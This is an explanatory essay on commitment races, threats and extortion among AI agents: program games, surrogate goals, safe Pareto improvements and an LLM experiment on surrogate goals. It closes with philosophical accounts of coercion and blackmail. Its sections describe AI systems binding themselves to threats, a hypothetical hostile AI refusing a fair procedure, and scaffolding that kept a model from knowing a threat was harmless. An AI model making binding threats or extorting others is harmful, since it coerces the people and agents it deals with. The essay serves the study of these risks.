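DiGiovanni grants that revising plans in this way would prevent some foolish commitments. If two agents were about to fight only because neither had thought of some impartial way to divide the prize, both could adopt it once they thought of it. Revising plans doesn't help if both have thought of everything and still decline to let the other's demand influence their own. They are then playing Chicken, each choosing without regard to the other's choice, and their initial beliefs about each other may differ.

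### Why a fair policy may not be enough

Accepting unfair offers just rarely enough to make them unprofitable gives the other side a reason to be fair, if it responds to incentives. DiGiovanni argues that a policy like this would settle bargaining in general only if either nearly all capable agents adopt it or those that don't adopt it choose their own policy as the best reply to it.

Agents might all adopt a policy of refusing threats if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as determining everyone else's. A driver facing an exact copy of herself should swerve, because the copy will do the same and two swerves are better than a crash. But DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents would be so alike. They may have to bargain over large stakes before they have become very capable. Two agents can also accept the same decision theory but disagree about how to model the situation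 or what counts as evidence about each other. The best way to bargain also depends on the other party, so an agent that has mostly met opponents who yield easily will have learned different habits from one that has mostly met opponents who refuse to yield.

Some people expect agents to converge on logical decision theory because those that follow it will prosper. DiGiovanni replies that an agent that follows causal decision theory can also make any commitment whose benefit comes from others seeing it, so it can prosper in the same way. Neither kind of agent benefits from committing to a fair demand when a harsher one looks better and nobody will see the commitment in time.

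He also discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, then makes a series of offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). They should eventually reach an outcome both will accept, which will be somewhat wasteful but much better than a fight. Neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

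DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in the procedure. He imagines a well-meaning AI called Friendly and a hostile one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down in a real confrontation, and doesn't much mind fighting. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more than it otherwise would have, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose.

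### Fair demands and common defence

Fair demands still have a practical advantage, because an even split looks reasonable to many kinds of agent, while a demand for 90 per cent looks reasonable mainly to the agent making it. DiGiovanni accepts this and adds that evolution tends to favour creatures that care about even divisions. With the original Chicken payoffs, the aggressive choice of going straight is a bad one if more than about 5 per cent of drivers refuse to swerve.

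Aggressors must know this, however, and must want to avoid a crash. Someone who wrongly thinks only 2 per cent of drivers are stubborn will go straight anyway, and in the last row of the table it would take more than 85 per cent to deter him. People who want fairness must also roughly agree on what is fair, which the two agents with the fuel did not. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that an agent can resist the other side's influence by not simulating that side until after committing. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster.

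Targets can also defend one another, as the ten people facing Alice's button could do by agreeing to retaliate together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) suggests giving AI agents unique identifiers so that they can acquire reputations, as sellers do in online marketplaces. A reputation is more useful for honest dealing than for extortion, because a threatener has to carry out threats at a loss to itself, and then escape punishment for them, to earn one.

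For a joint defence to work, the targets must be able to find out who threatened whom and punish the culprit without losing more than they are willing to lose. The threatener must also learn of their agreement before it commits to the threat. Kokotajlo considers the argument that threats and damaging fights should be rare among AI systems because they are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI might commit itself just by altering its code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. An AI might also not expect to live among other powerful agents that would bully it for showing weakness. He adds that people do make brutal threats and get into damaging fights, especially where no authority exists to stop them.

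### Reading the other side's code

Unlike people, computer programs can in principle inspect each other before acting. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Suppose each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and the programs can read each other. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting something else.

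DiGiovanni credits this idea to McAfee and notes that agents that follow causal decision theory can use it too, since one program's text causes the other's behaviour. The simple version fails if the two programs differ by a single character. In later versions, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, or runs the other to see what it does.

These methods work best when both sides want the same result and distrust is the only obstacle. In Chicken they may want different results. Suppose two companies each build a driver that tosses a coin to decide who swerves when it meets an identical program, and goes straight when it meets any other. Drivers from different companies will always crash, even though they follow the same rule. A more flexible program could ignore differences in wording, but if one company thinks a coin toss is fair and the other thinks its own driver should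 win 60 per cent of the time, they still need a way to settle that disagreement.

An agent may also be unable to predict another agent even if it can read the other's program. Gibbard imagines two robots, Amma and Akua, playing *ampeh*, a Ghanaian game in which two girls clap and then jump on one foot. Amma tries to land on the same foot as Akua, and Akua tries to land on a different one. Each can see the other's program. If Amma could predict Akua in time, she would match her, and if Akua could predict Amma in time, she would avoid a match. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them can't predict the other in time.

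Timing also matters. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and both have locked in the demand before they finish checking. Reading code prevents this only if, before either is bound, each side can examine the program the other will actually run. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find a practical use.

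### Binding promises and binding threats

Better commitment tools would help honest agents cooperate, but Hammond and colleagues warn that any agent able to make binding promises can probably make binding threats too. An AI system that can prove it will delete a customer's private data is easier to trust, but the same kind of proof could convince a target that an AI-controlled weapon will fire unless the target meets a complicated set of demands.

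Promises can also make threats more profitable. A company whose files a hacker has locked with ransomware has little reason to pay if it thinks he will keep them locked anyway. If he can bind himself to restore them on payment, he removes this doubt, which Schelling saw as the blackmailer's difficulty, and more victims will pay. A ban on binding threats would be hard to write without affecting promises too. It might also deprive targets of one of their main defences, a commitment never to pay.

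Some commitments are credible only because nobody can call them off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if Soviet leaders were incapacitated. Making such a system harder to stop makes it a better deterrent, but also worsens the result of a false alarm. Leaving people in charge may not help much if they trust the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to overrule it, but decided to trust it.

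## The case for making threats harmless

Refusing threats may make them rarer, but a threatener who misjudges Bob, or who has committed herself to punishing everyone, can still press the button and cost him $10,000. Another approach is to accept that threateners will sometimes carry out their threats, and to change what those threats destroy.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann set out the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). A surrogate goal is an extra goal that attracts threats, chosen so that carrying them out hurts nobody the agent serves. In his example, a woman who fears death threats makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter can then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody dies if he carries out the threat. Baumann doubts that people could change their goals like this, but someone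 might build an AI system with such a goal from the start.

Suppose Bob leaves his affairs to an AI agent and tells it to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money exactly as it would treat her pressing the button. She can now threaten to burn the money unless the agent sends her $1,000.

| Ending | Alice has, with either threat | Bob has, if she threatened to press the button | Bob has, if she threatened to burn $500 |
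|---|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | $11,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Agent refuses, Alice punishes | $9,500 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Agent refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the agent gives in 80 per cent of the time and Alice always punishes a refusal, she gains $700 on average from either threat. Bob loses an average of $2,800 if she threatens to press the button and $800 if she threatens to burn money.

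The agent still pays that $800 when it yields, so a surrogate goal does not stop extortion. Bob can combine a surrogate goal with other defences, such as paying only some of the time. When he paid just under a third of the time, a threat from Alice cost him about $7,000 on average. If she burned money instead of pressing the button, the same policy would cost him about $333.

A surrogate goal needs careful design. Baumann chose the sphere because such objects almost never occur naturally, so the woman will not waste effort preventing them. Alternatively, she could care about the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat, but then she has to tell threats from ordinary bargaining. The new goal must also be separate from the old one. If she chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, a death threat would target both goals. An extorter might still threaten her life and the sphere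 together to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests that she should dread larger spheres more, so that an extorter can make a stronger threat by threatening to create a larger sphere.

Baumann also considers a surrogate goal of preventing something good. Bob's agent might dread Alice giving $500 to a hospital, in which case every threat she carried out would help patients. He thinks this version is especially fragile.

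Yudkowsky objected that an agent might not keep its surrogate goal. Once it dreads the sphere, it has a reason to shield that goal with another surrogate. It could also delete the goal, since nobody would make the sphere except to threaten it. Baumann answers that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky suggested choosing an event that sometimes happens anyway and is easy to prevent, which would give the agent a reason to go on caring about it. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals, because it would respond as though the sphere mattered if that were the best policy.

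### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turn the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off and usually makes somebody better off. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain well. By default both countries raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

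Each parliament can instead tell its commission to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were the war. These instructions apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions use without armies | True payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
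| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same problem as before, but a clash no longer hurts either country.

To state the definition, let Γ be the original game and Γ′ the changed one. In Γ′, the representatives may have fewer options and may value outcomes differently. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome they reach when they play Γ, and let *u*i be the true payoff of principal *i*, one of the parties they represent. Then Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

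*u*i(Π(Γ′)) ≥ *u*i(Π(Γ)) for every principal *i*, with certainty.

In words, however the representatives would have played the original game, every principal does at least as well in the changed one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. First, the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. So if both commissions would have used armies to demand the desert, both will demand it without armies.

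This is why nobody needs to forecast the bargaining. An agreement to toss a coin for the desert would be worth 1 to each country on average. If Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia would back down, it expects to get 2, so it will reject the coin toss. But it can accept the new instructions, because it would still expect to get 2. Bobbesia may be just as confident that Aliceland would back down, so it can accept them too. If each commission in fact demanded the desert a quarter of the time, they would clash one time in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

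The second assumption is open to doubt. Schelling showed that people often coordinate by relying on names and context, and a commission might make bolder demands when the "war" is only a quarrel between two unarmed leaders. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that matters as part of the game, which protects the assumption but makes it harder to find two games that count as the same.

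Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply the method to players who choose for themselves. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers agree to write their choices on slips of paper, and a binding contract sets the outcome for each pair of slips. The contract moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, and if both choose to go straight, each gets −2 instead of −9.

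The money for this comes from a full concession by the second driver, which gives the first driver 8 and her nothing. She would never normally choose this, but under the contract she concedes and he pays her part of his gain. If both write that they will go straight, the contract still makes them crash for real 5 times in 12. A clash has to remain harmful because these drivers can't pretend to fear a harmless one, and without that fear they would play differently.

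### Tests with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, appears to report the first experiment on surrogate goals. The experiment uses 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money. The researchers wanted a model with a surrogate goal to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one before it had that goal.

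The researchers tried four methods:

- Prompting: they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model further on examples of the responses they wanted.
- Three-step scaffolding: a program asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the translation.
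- Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator: this worked in the same way, but the researchers trained a model specially for the translation.

The scaffolded methods ran each step in a separate conversation, so the model that made the final decision was never told that the original threat was harmless. That information might have led it to refuse.

The models were November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, all now several generations old. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. The researchers had to write instructions to correct both tendencies before testing the models.

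The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to surrogate and ordinary threats. The rates matched most closely with fine-tuning, slightly less closely with three-step scaffolding, and much less closely with prompting. With GPT-3.5, the scaffolding result is weak because the model refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. Neither fine-tuning nor scaffolding measurably changed how models responded to ordinary threats, but prompting did.

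A surrogate goal also should not change an agent's behavior when nobody is threatening it. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning for a reason other than a threat, and estimated how much each method changed the model's choices.

| Method | Typical change in the chance of preventing a fire |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
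| Prompting, with written reasoning before the answer | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers favour scaffolding overall because it had the fewest side effects.

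The experiment covers only the target's side of the arrangement. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, and the models could only give in or refuse. In reality, the restaurant owner might respond to the rumours with his own advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response would be when a company burns its own money.

### Whether the threatener believes it

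Alice will threaten to burn money only if she thinks Bob's agent cares whether it is burned. If she doesn't, she will threaten to press the button instead, and Bob will be no worse off than he would have been without the surrogate goal. Lying about what his agent cares about could give Bob the benefit of a surrogate goal only if Alice believed him. Otherwise, she would go back to threatening to press the button.

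People usually infer what others value from how they behave. As *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out, someone who keeps avoiding death cares about survival, whereas a well-designed surrogate goal hardly affects ordinary behaviour. Bob's agent could prove its sincerity by spending money to prevent fires, but that would be wasteful. Threateners also rely on what they know about people in general. Someone in a fist fight won't believe that his opponent dreads a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. A punch may also knock the opponent out, which a light tap can't do.

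AI agents may be easier to believe if others can inspect their goals or simulate them accurately. Bob could also publish his agent's instructions. He should do so before they take effect, because once the agent cares about burning money, it has a reason to hide that it does.

### Which threat the threatener prefers

Even if Alice believes the agent has the surrogate goal, she has no reason to choose the harmless threat, since both threats are worth $700 to her. Bob can give her a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to yield to the button, or by having it take the burning of a smaller sum as seriously as the button. If burning $490 works as well as pressing the button, the harmless threat is worth $702 to her.

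A small inducement may not be enough if Alice knows something Bob doesn't. Suppose again that the fear she inspires by ruining him is worth $300 to her, so that pressing the button costs her only $200 on balance. Burning money frightens nobody else, so she would switch to that threat only if Bob's agent responded to a threat to burn less than $200, say $190. But this would make threats more attractive to people who don't value a frightening reputation. For them, a threat to press the button pays only if it works more than 33 per cent of the time, while a threat to burn $190 pays if it works more than 16 per cent of the time. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem and finds that it is hard to redirect threats without also making them more or less attractive.

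An extorter may also prefer a death threat if the target has a family. A death threat frightens the family too, while a threat to make a platinum sphere frightens only the target unless his family has adopted the same surrogate goal.

A surrogate goal does not redirect harm that the other side has its own reasons to cause. If Alice profits from running a machine that spoils Bob's goods, she will run it whatever surrogate goal his agent has. The method works on contrived threats, but even then it fails if Alice enjoys hurting Bob.

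### The temptation to refuse

Once punishment no longer harms Bob, he would like his agent to refuse every time Alice threatens to burn money, so that he keeps his $10,000. But if Alice expects this, the harmless threat is useless to her, and she goes back to threatening him with the button. If Bob has already made his agent more stubborn towards every threat, he is now more likely to be ruined than before.

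This can happen without anyone planning it. A company with many agents will tend to keep those that earn the most, and where most threats are harmless, agents that refuse to give in will earn the most. Over time, the company's agents could become too stubborn for surrogate threats to work, even if each one had treated surrogate and real threats alike.

Bob could try to commit to giving in as often as he would have without a surrogate goal. In a single dispute, he might hire a lawyer whose fee falls by the same amount whether Alice burns $500 or presses the button. The lawyer then has good reason to ignore Bob when he begs her never to give in. But he may have chosen her because she was stubborn. The commitment is even harder to check when Bob makes many decisions over several years, because nobody can observe how he would have acted if surrogate goals had never existed.

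The Center on Long-Term Risk, which compares this problem to moral hazard, has proposed two standards for such a promise. The looser one requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. The stricter one requires the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 per cent without the scheme, meets the looser standard but fails the stricter one. It may help if an agent adopts its surrogate goal before it decides how to bargain. It will then truly want to prevent surrogate threats from being carried out, so it has no reason to become more stubborn.

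### Getting both sides to take part

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but each party may worry that others will stay out and bargain harder against those who join. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025). Their players have beliefs about how the bargaining will go and act through programs that can read one another.

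One proposed solution is a renegotiation clause. Suppose two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause saying that if their demands clash and the other has a matching clause, they will fight for control without the device. Neither changes its demand. Under certain assumptions, each player prefers to include such a clause, and no player ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other side asked for.

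Those assumptions are strong. The players must commit at the same time, and each must be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. They must also not expect anyone who rejects the clause to bargain harder against those who accept it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since noted that one of the published algorithms needs revision because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

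The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. One might want to replace a war with a lottery, while the other prefers a simulated war whose result both promise to honour. If Fearon's two states were each certain of victory, both could accept a simulated war, since each would expect the full $100 from it and only $80 from a real one, but they could not agree on the odds for a lottery.

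### More threats than before

Some people who would be unwilling to ruin Bob might be willing to burn their own money. The law may also punish a threat to press the button but not a threat to burn money. If Alice faced an expected $500 in fines for the first threat and none for the second, the first would have to work more than 67 per cent of the time to be profitable, and the second more than 33 per cent.

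Bob could respond by making surrogate threats less attractive, but Baumann warns that threateners who lose by the change may punish people for adopting surrogate goals by targeting what those people originally cared about. Baumann would prefer a surrogate goal that stays as easy or as hard to threaten as the original when prices, laws and technology change. Such a goal is difficult to find, since a new platinum mine could make spheres cheap without making murder any easier.

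Each threat now costs Bob $800 on average instead of $2,800, so he still gains from the surrogate goal unless he receives more than 3.5 times as many threats. His neighbours may be worse off, because Alice can use the money his agent pays her to threaten people who have no surrogate goal.

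## The moral objection to coercive threats

Suppose Alice threatens to burn $500 of her own money, and Bob's agent pays her $1,000 not to. Many people would say that Alice has wronged Bob by using a threat to get his money, even though no money was burned and nobody was hurt.

White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, asks what the wrong of a coercive threat consists of. In White's example, Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or he'll be sorry. It would be wrong for her to beat him up, but Brown stays away, so she never does. Brown may not be afraid either, since he can stay safe by obeying her. If he has a complaint, it must be about something she has already done.

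### Nozick's account of coercion

Much of the modern debate goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008) observes that most philosophers since then have explained coercion by how a threat changes the target's situation.

Nozick thought that coercion was connected with freedom but not the same as a loss of it. If a man doesn't know that the police would catch him robbing a bank, he is not free to rob it, but nobody has coerced him. A bluffer can coerce people even if he could never have done what he threatened. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, lists Nozick's conditions. In the case of the button, Alice coerces Bob into paying if all of these are true:

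- She knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if he refuses.
- The consequence makes refusing much less attractive to him.
- She chose the consequence partly because it makes refusing worse for him.
- He knows that she has threatened him.
- He pays, partly to avoid the consequence.
- The consequence would leave him worse off.

The condition about her reasons separates threats from warnings, much as Elhauge's test does. The handout treats one case as disputed, that of an employer who would close his factory anyway if the workers voted for a union, but who announces this to influence the vote.

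The last condition excludes harmless cases, such as someone who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. It also requires a baseline. Nozick uses the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every day promises not to beat him tomorrow if he does a task. This is an offer by the predicted baseline, because the slave would otherwise get his usual beating, but a threat by the moral baseline, because the owner ought not to beat him or own him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the course of events the target would prefer. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the owner is threatening him.

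This rule can also select the predicted baseline. Suppose an addict's regular dealer says he will supply today's drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality may require the dealer to sell no drugs, but the addict would prefer him to sell them as usual, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat. The handout objects that a shop that sharply raises its bread price after keeping it the same all year may be making a bad offer but isn't threatening anyone. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote an influential book on coercion, thought the right baseline depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

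### Why the threat itself might be wrong

Nozick's conditions say when one person has coerced another, but not why coercion is wrong. White discusses three approaches.

One explanation of why coercive threats are wrong is that they undermine the target's autonomy, so that he acts against his will. This explains little if an autonomous choice just means one that nobody coerced, so its defenders need an independent account of autonomy. Harry Frankfurt proposed that a threat coerces someone if it gives him an irresistible desire to escape the penalty, and he would prefer not to act on that desire. White replies that a man who hands over his wallet to stay alive fully endorses his desire to live, although he wishes the mugger had never threatened him. Threats mostly work by changing which choice is reasonable, and people who respond to such changes are usually exercising their judgement.

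White also imagines a supervisor who wants an employee's reports by the end of the day. She may threaten to fire him but not to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. The threat to his tyres puts less pressure on him, so the amount of pressure can't explain why only that threat is wrong.

A. J. Julius argues instead that coercive threats are wrong because the threatener gets people to do things without regard to their own reasons for acting. A mugger's victim, for example, has no reason to hand over his money apart from the threat. But a basketball coach who makes latecomers run laps also adds a reason, because she doubts that the players' own reasons for being punctual will be enough. Julius's principle would condemn the coach, but it seems to White that she does nothing wrong.

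Other philosophers focus on whether the threatener has a right to do what she threatens. White calls the link between the wrongness of the threat and the wrongness of the threatened act "deontic dependence" and accepts a weak version of it: other things equal, it is wrong to influence someone by threatening an act that would itself be wrong. White rejects a stronger version, which adds that the threat is wrong only if the act is, because threats such as blackmail can be wrong even when the threatened act is permissible.

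Even the weak version needs an explanation, since assaulting Brown and telling him about a possible assault are very different acts. Vinit Haksar argues that a threatener is ready to do wrong, and that this readiness is itself wrong. But a bluffer isn't ready to do wrong, and her victim seems to have the same complaint as the victim of a serious threat. Japa Pallikkathayil argues that a wrongful threat removes an option the target is entitled to, such as keeping both his money and his life, and so makes real consent impossible. White objects that someone who threatens to pour beer on your head if you sit at a bar removes the option of sitting there with a dry head, but someone who takes the last free stool removes the same option without wronging you.

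### Making someone else responsible

In White's view, Green wrongs Brown by making him responsible for her conduct. Adults are responsible for making sure they act permissibly. By letting her behaviour depend on where Brown goes, Green refuses this responsibility and leaves Brown to ensure that she doesn't assault him. She still has a duty not to assault him and would deserve blame if she did. White compares the situation to stolen property, which one person holds but another rightfully owns.

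This account keeps part of each of the other approaches. Green gives Brown a reason to stay away that he should never have had to consider, and uses it to overcome Brown's own reasons for going. She can't honestly say that he is choosing freely in unfortunate circumstances, because she is responsible for those circumstances. The account also explains why a warning differs from a threat. If a friend tells you that bad-tempered Ralph punches people who mention his nose, you have something new to worry about, but your friend hasn't refused any responsibility of his own.

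White's account also covers some threats to do things the threatener has a right to do. Suppose a writer threatens to burn the only copy of his book unless you go on a date with him. He has a right to burn it, but you shouldn't have to protect him from his own folly when deciding whether to go out with him. Alice's threat to burn $500 is similar. The money is hers, but Bob's agent shouldn't have to pay her not to burn it.

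### Threats as a use of power

In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson criticizes the principle, used by the legal scholar Mitchell Berman, that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to threaten to do it. Picking your pocket is wrong, but if a man announces that he will do it, the announcement mainly gives you a chance to protect your wallet. It isn't clear that he wrongs you by making it.

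Anderson also compares a man who falsely tells you that somebody else plans to attack you with a man who falsely tells you that he plans to attack you himself. The first man has deceived you, but his lie might be just as bad if he had invented a flood instead. The second may have committed assault, and how serious his act is depends on what he threatened to do. Since he never meant to do it, a wrongful intention can't explain the difference.

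Anderson's explanation is that threateners use power they have over their targets. A threat is credible only if the threatener seems able to do the harm and the target can't easily avoid it, prevent it or retaliate. A mugger rarely has to prove that he is dangerous, because earlier muggers have hurt people. If people in a town often said "I'm going to kill you" but nobody there had ever killed anyone, the words would not work as a threat. A threatener who uses this kind of power restricts what the target can do, which is often a wrong in itself.

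These arguments do more damage to Berman's principle than to White's account. Unlike someone who lies about another person's plans, a bluffer tells her target that her own conduct depends on his choices. A man who can protect his wallet by buttoning his pocket hardly has to take charge of a thief's behaviour. White and Anderson differ more over what makes an ordinary threat acceptable. White asks whether the threatener has refused a responsibility that is hers. Anderson thinks that any threat relying on this sort of power needs a justification, even a state's threat to imprison thieves.

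### The paradox of blackmail

It is legal to tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, and it is legal to ask him for $100. But threatening to tell her unless he pays is a crime throughout the United States. Lawyers call this the paradox of blackmail.

Nozick's conditions don't depend on whether the blackmailer has a right to tell. If he would normally have kept quiet, exposure leaves the husband worse off than the predicted baseline, so the blackmailer can coerce him. On Frankfurt's account, the husband is also coerced if he can't resist his fear of exposure and would rather not act on it, but so are some employees who fear dismissal. Julius's principle condemns both the blackmailer and the coach. The strong version of deontic dependence clears the blackmailer whenever he would be free to tell, and the weak version leaves the question open.

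White considers how a blackmailer decides whether to reveal a secret. Red may be permitted to tell Gold's spouse about Gold's affair, but he should first weigh the pain it would cause against the reasons for telling. If he offers to keep quiet for money, Gold's willingness to pay decides the matter instead. If he threatens to tell unless Gold confesses, he may still be taking those reasons seriously, so White finds this threat less objectionable.

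Anderson's account can condemn blackmail even if exposure violates nobody's rights, because the blackmailer is using his power over the victim. It has more difficulty explaining why it is better for Red to demand a confession from Gold than to demand money, since Red has the same power either way. Anderson could reply that both threats need a justification and that only the demand for a confession has one.

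In *Competing Theories of Blackmail* (2010), Robinson, Cahill and Bartels tested whether ordinary people share the intuitions that scholars rely on. They gave 129 people 11 scenarios in which Brian threatens Victor, designed to distinguish between rival theories. Participants rated whether Brian deserved criminal liability, from −3 ("definitely no") to 3 ("definitely yes"), and answered other questions to check that they understood each scenario as intended.

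In Berman's theory, a threat is blackmail if carrying it out would be wrong, and a bad motive can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Someone who is willing to sell his silence and later reveals the secret is probably retaliating for not getting paid rather than trying to inform anyone.

| Brian's demand and threat | Average rating | Would Berman's theory impose liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,000, or he reports that Victor killed a man | 2.5 | Yes |
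| Cut down a tree, or he posts photographs of Victor having sex | 2.3 | Yes |
| Pay $500, or he reports Victor for cheating in a police entrance exam | 1.6 | Yes |
| Pay $1, or he reports that Victor killed a man | 1.5 | Yes |
| Pay $10,000, or he reveals that Victor makes his famous cupcakes from a packet | 1.3 | Yes |
| Pay $1,000, or he tells their anti-smoking boss that Victor smokes | 0.7 | Yes |
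| Pay $4,000 for his work so far, or he publishes a damaging biography | 0.2 | No |
| Pay the bank's penalty, or he forecloses, hoping that Victor's wife will leave him | −0.5 | Yes |
| Withdraw from the police, or he reports Victor for cheating in the exam | −1.1 | No |
| Stay sober, get treatment and give to charity, or he reports Victor's drinking | −1.6 | No |
| Pay $1,000 for damage to his car, or he sues | −2.5 | No |

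Opinions on the biography were too divided to count either way. Berman's theory matched the average judgement in nine of the other ten scenarios, failing only on the banker. Leo Katz's similar theory, which makes an exception for trivial demands, matched eight. James Lindgren's theory, that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer bargains with something that belongs to others, such as the public's interest in catching a killer, also matched eight. Joel Feinberg's theory about breaches of legal duty and Joseph Isenbergh's economic theory matched seven each. George Fletcher's theory, that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer can keep coming back for more, matched six.

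Only the Model Penal Code's approach, which 19 American jurisdictions follow, matched all ten. The code, a model statute, excuses people who demand only something reasonably related to the subject of the threat, such as an end to misconduct or repayment for harm.

The scores make the theories look somewhat better than they are, because all the theories agreed on two of the ten scenarios, the first and last in the table. The researchers also excluded people who gave unexpected answers to either of these. This may have removed some people who sincerely think blackmail should be legal, although the researchers thought the excluded people's other answers looked arbitrary.

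The two exam-cheating scenarios are a good test of White's distinction. Brian has the same evidence and makes the same threat in both, but participants favoured liability when he wanted $500 and opposed it when he wanted Victor to withdraw. This fits White's comparison between demanding money and demanding a confession, although participants were judging criminal liability, not whether Brian had wronged Victor. They were also more likely to favour liability when they thought exposure would do Victor more harm (median correlation 0.41), while the size of the demand and the seriousness of Victor's misconduct made almost no difference. These results give some support to treating the person threatened as the victim.

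### Which beings a threat can wrong

In all these cases the target is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. In other cases the target may not be one, and some threats endanger other moral patients. If the objection to threats is based on autonomy, it is to one agent controlling another's choices; if on welfare, to making a being's life worse, including by frightening it or putting it at risk; and if on rights, to treating a being in ways it has a claim against. White's view is closest to the rights-based account, though White doubts that people have a separate right not to worry about others' misconduct.

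| Case | Autonomy | Welfare | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is a person | Wrongs the target | Wrongs the target if it ends up worse off | Wrongs the target |
| The target has goals but no welfare | Wrongs the target if its choices matter for their own sake | Wrongs only others who lose by the threat | Wrongs the target if having goals is enough to have rights |
| Third parties are the hostages | Wrongs the target | Wrongs any hostage or target who ends up worse off or at risk | Wrongs the target and probably the hostages |
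| The threatener creates beings in order to threaten them | Wrongs the target | Wrongs the beings if their lives are bad or at risk, and the target if it loses | Wrongs the target and probably the beings |

Suppose someone threatens a person, Brown, to keep him from going to Malibu. If Brown has no interest in going and isn't frightened, there is little to object to on an account based on welfare. There is even less to object to if a threat gets a sick man to take medicine he needs. Both threats can still be objectionable on accounts based on autonomy or rights, though a good purpose might outweigh the objection.

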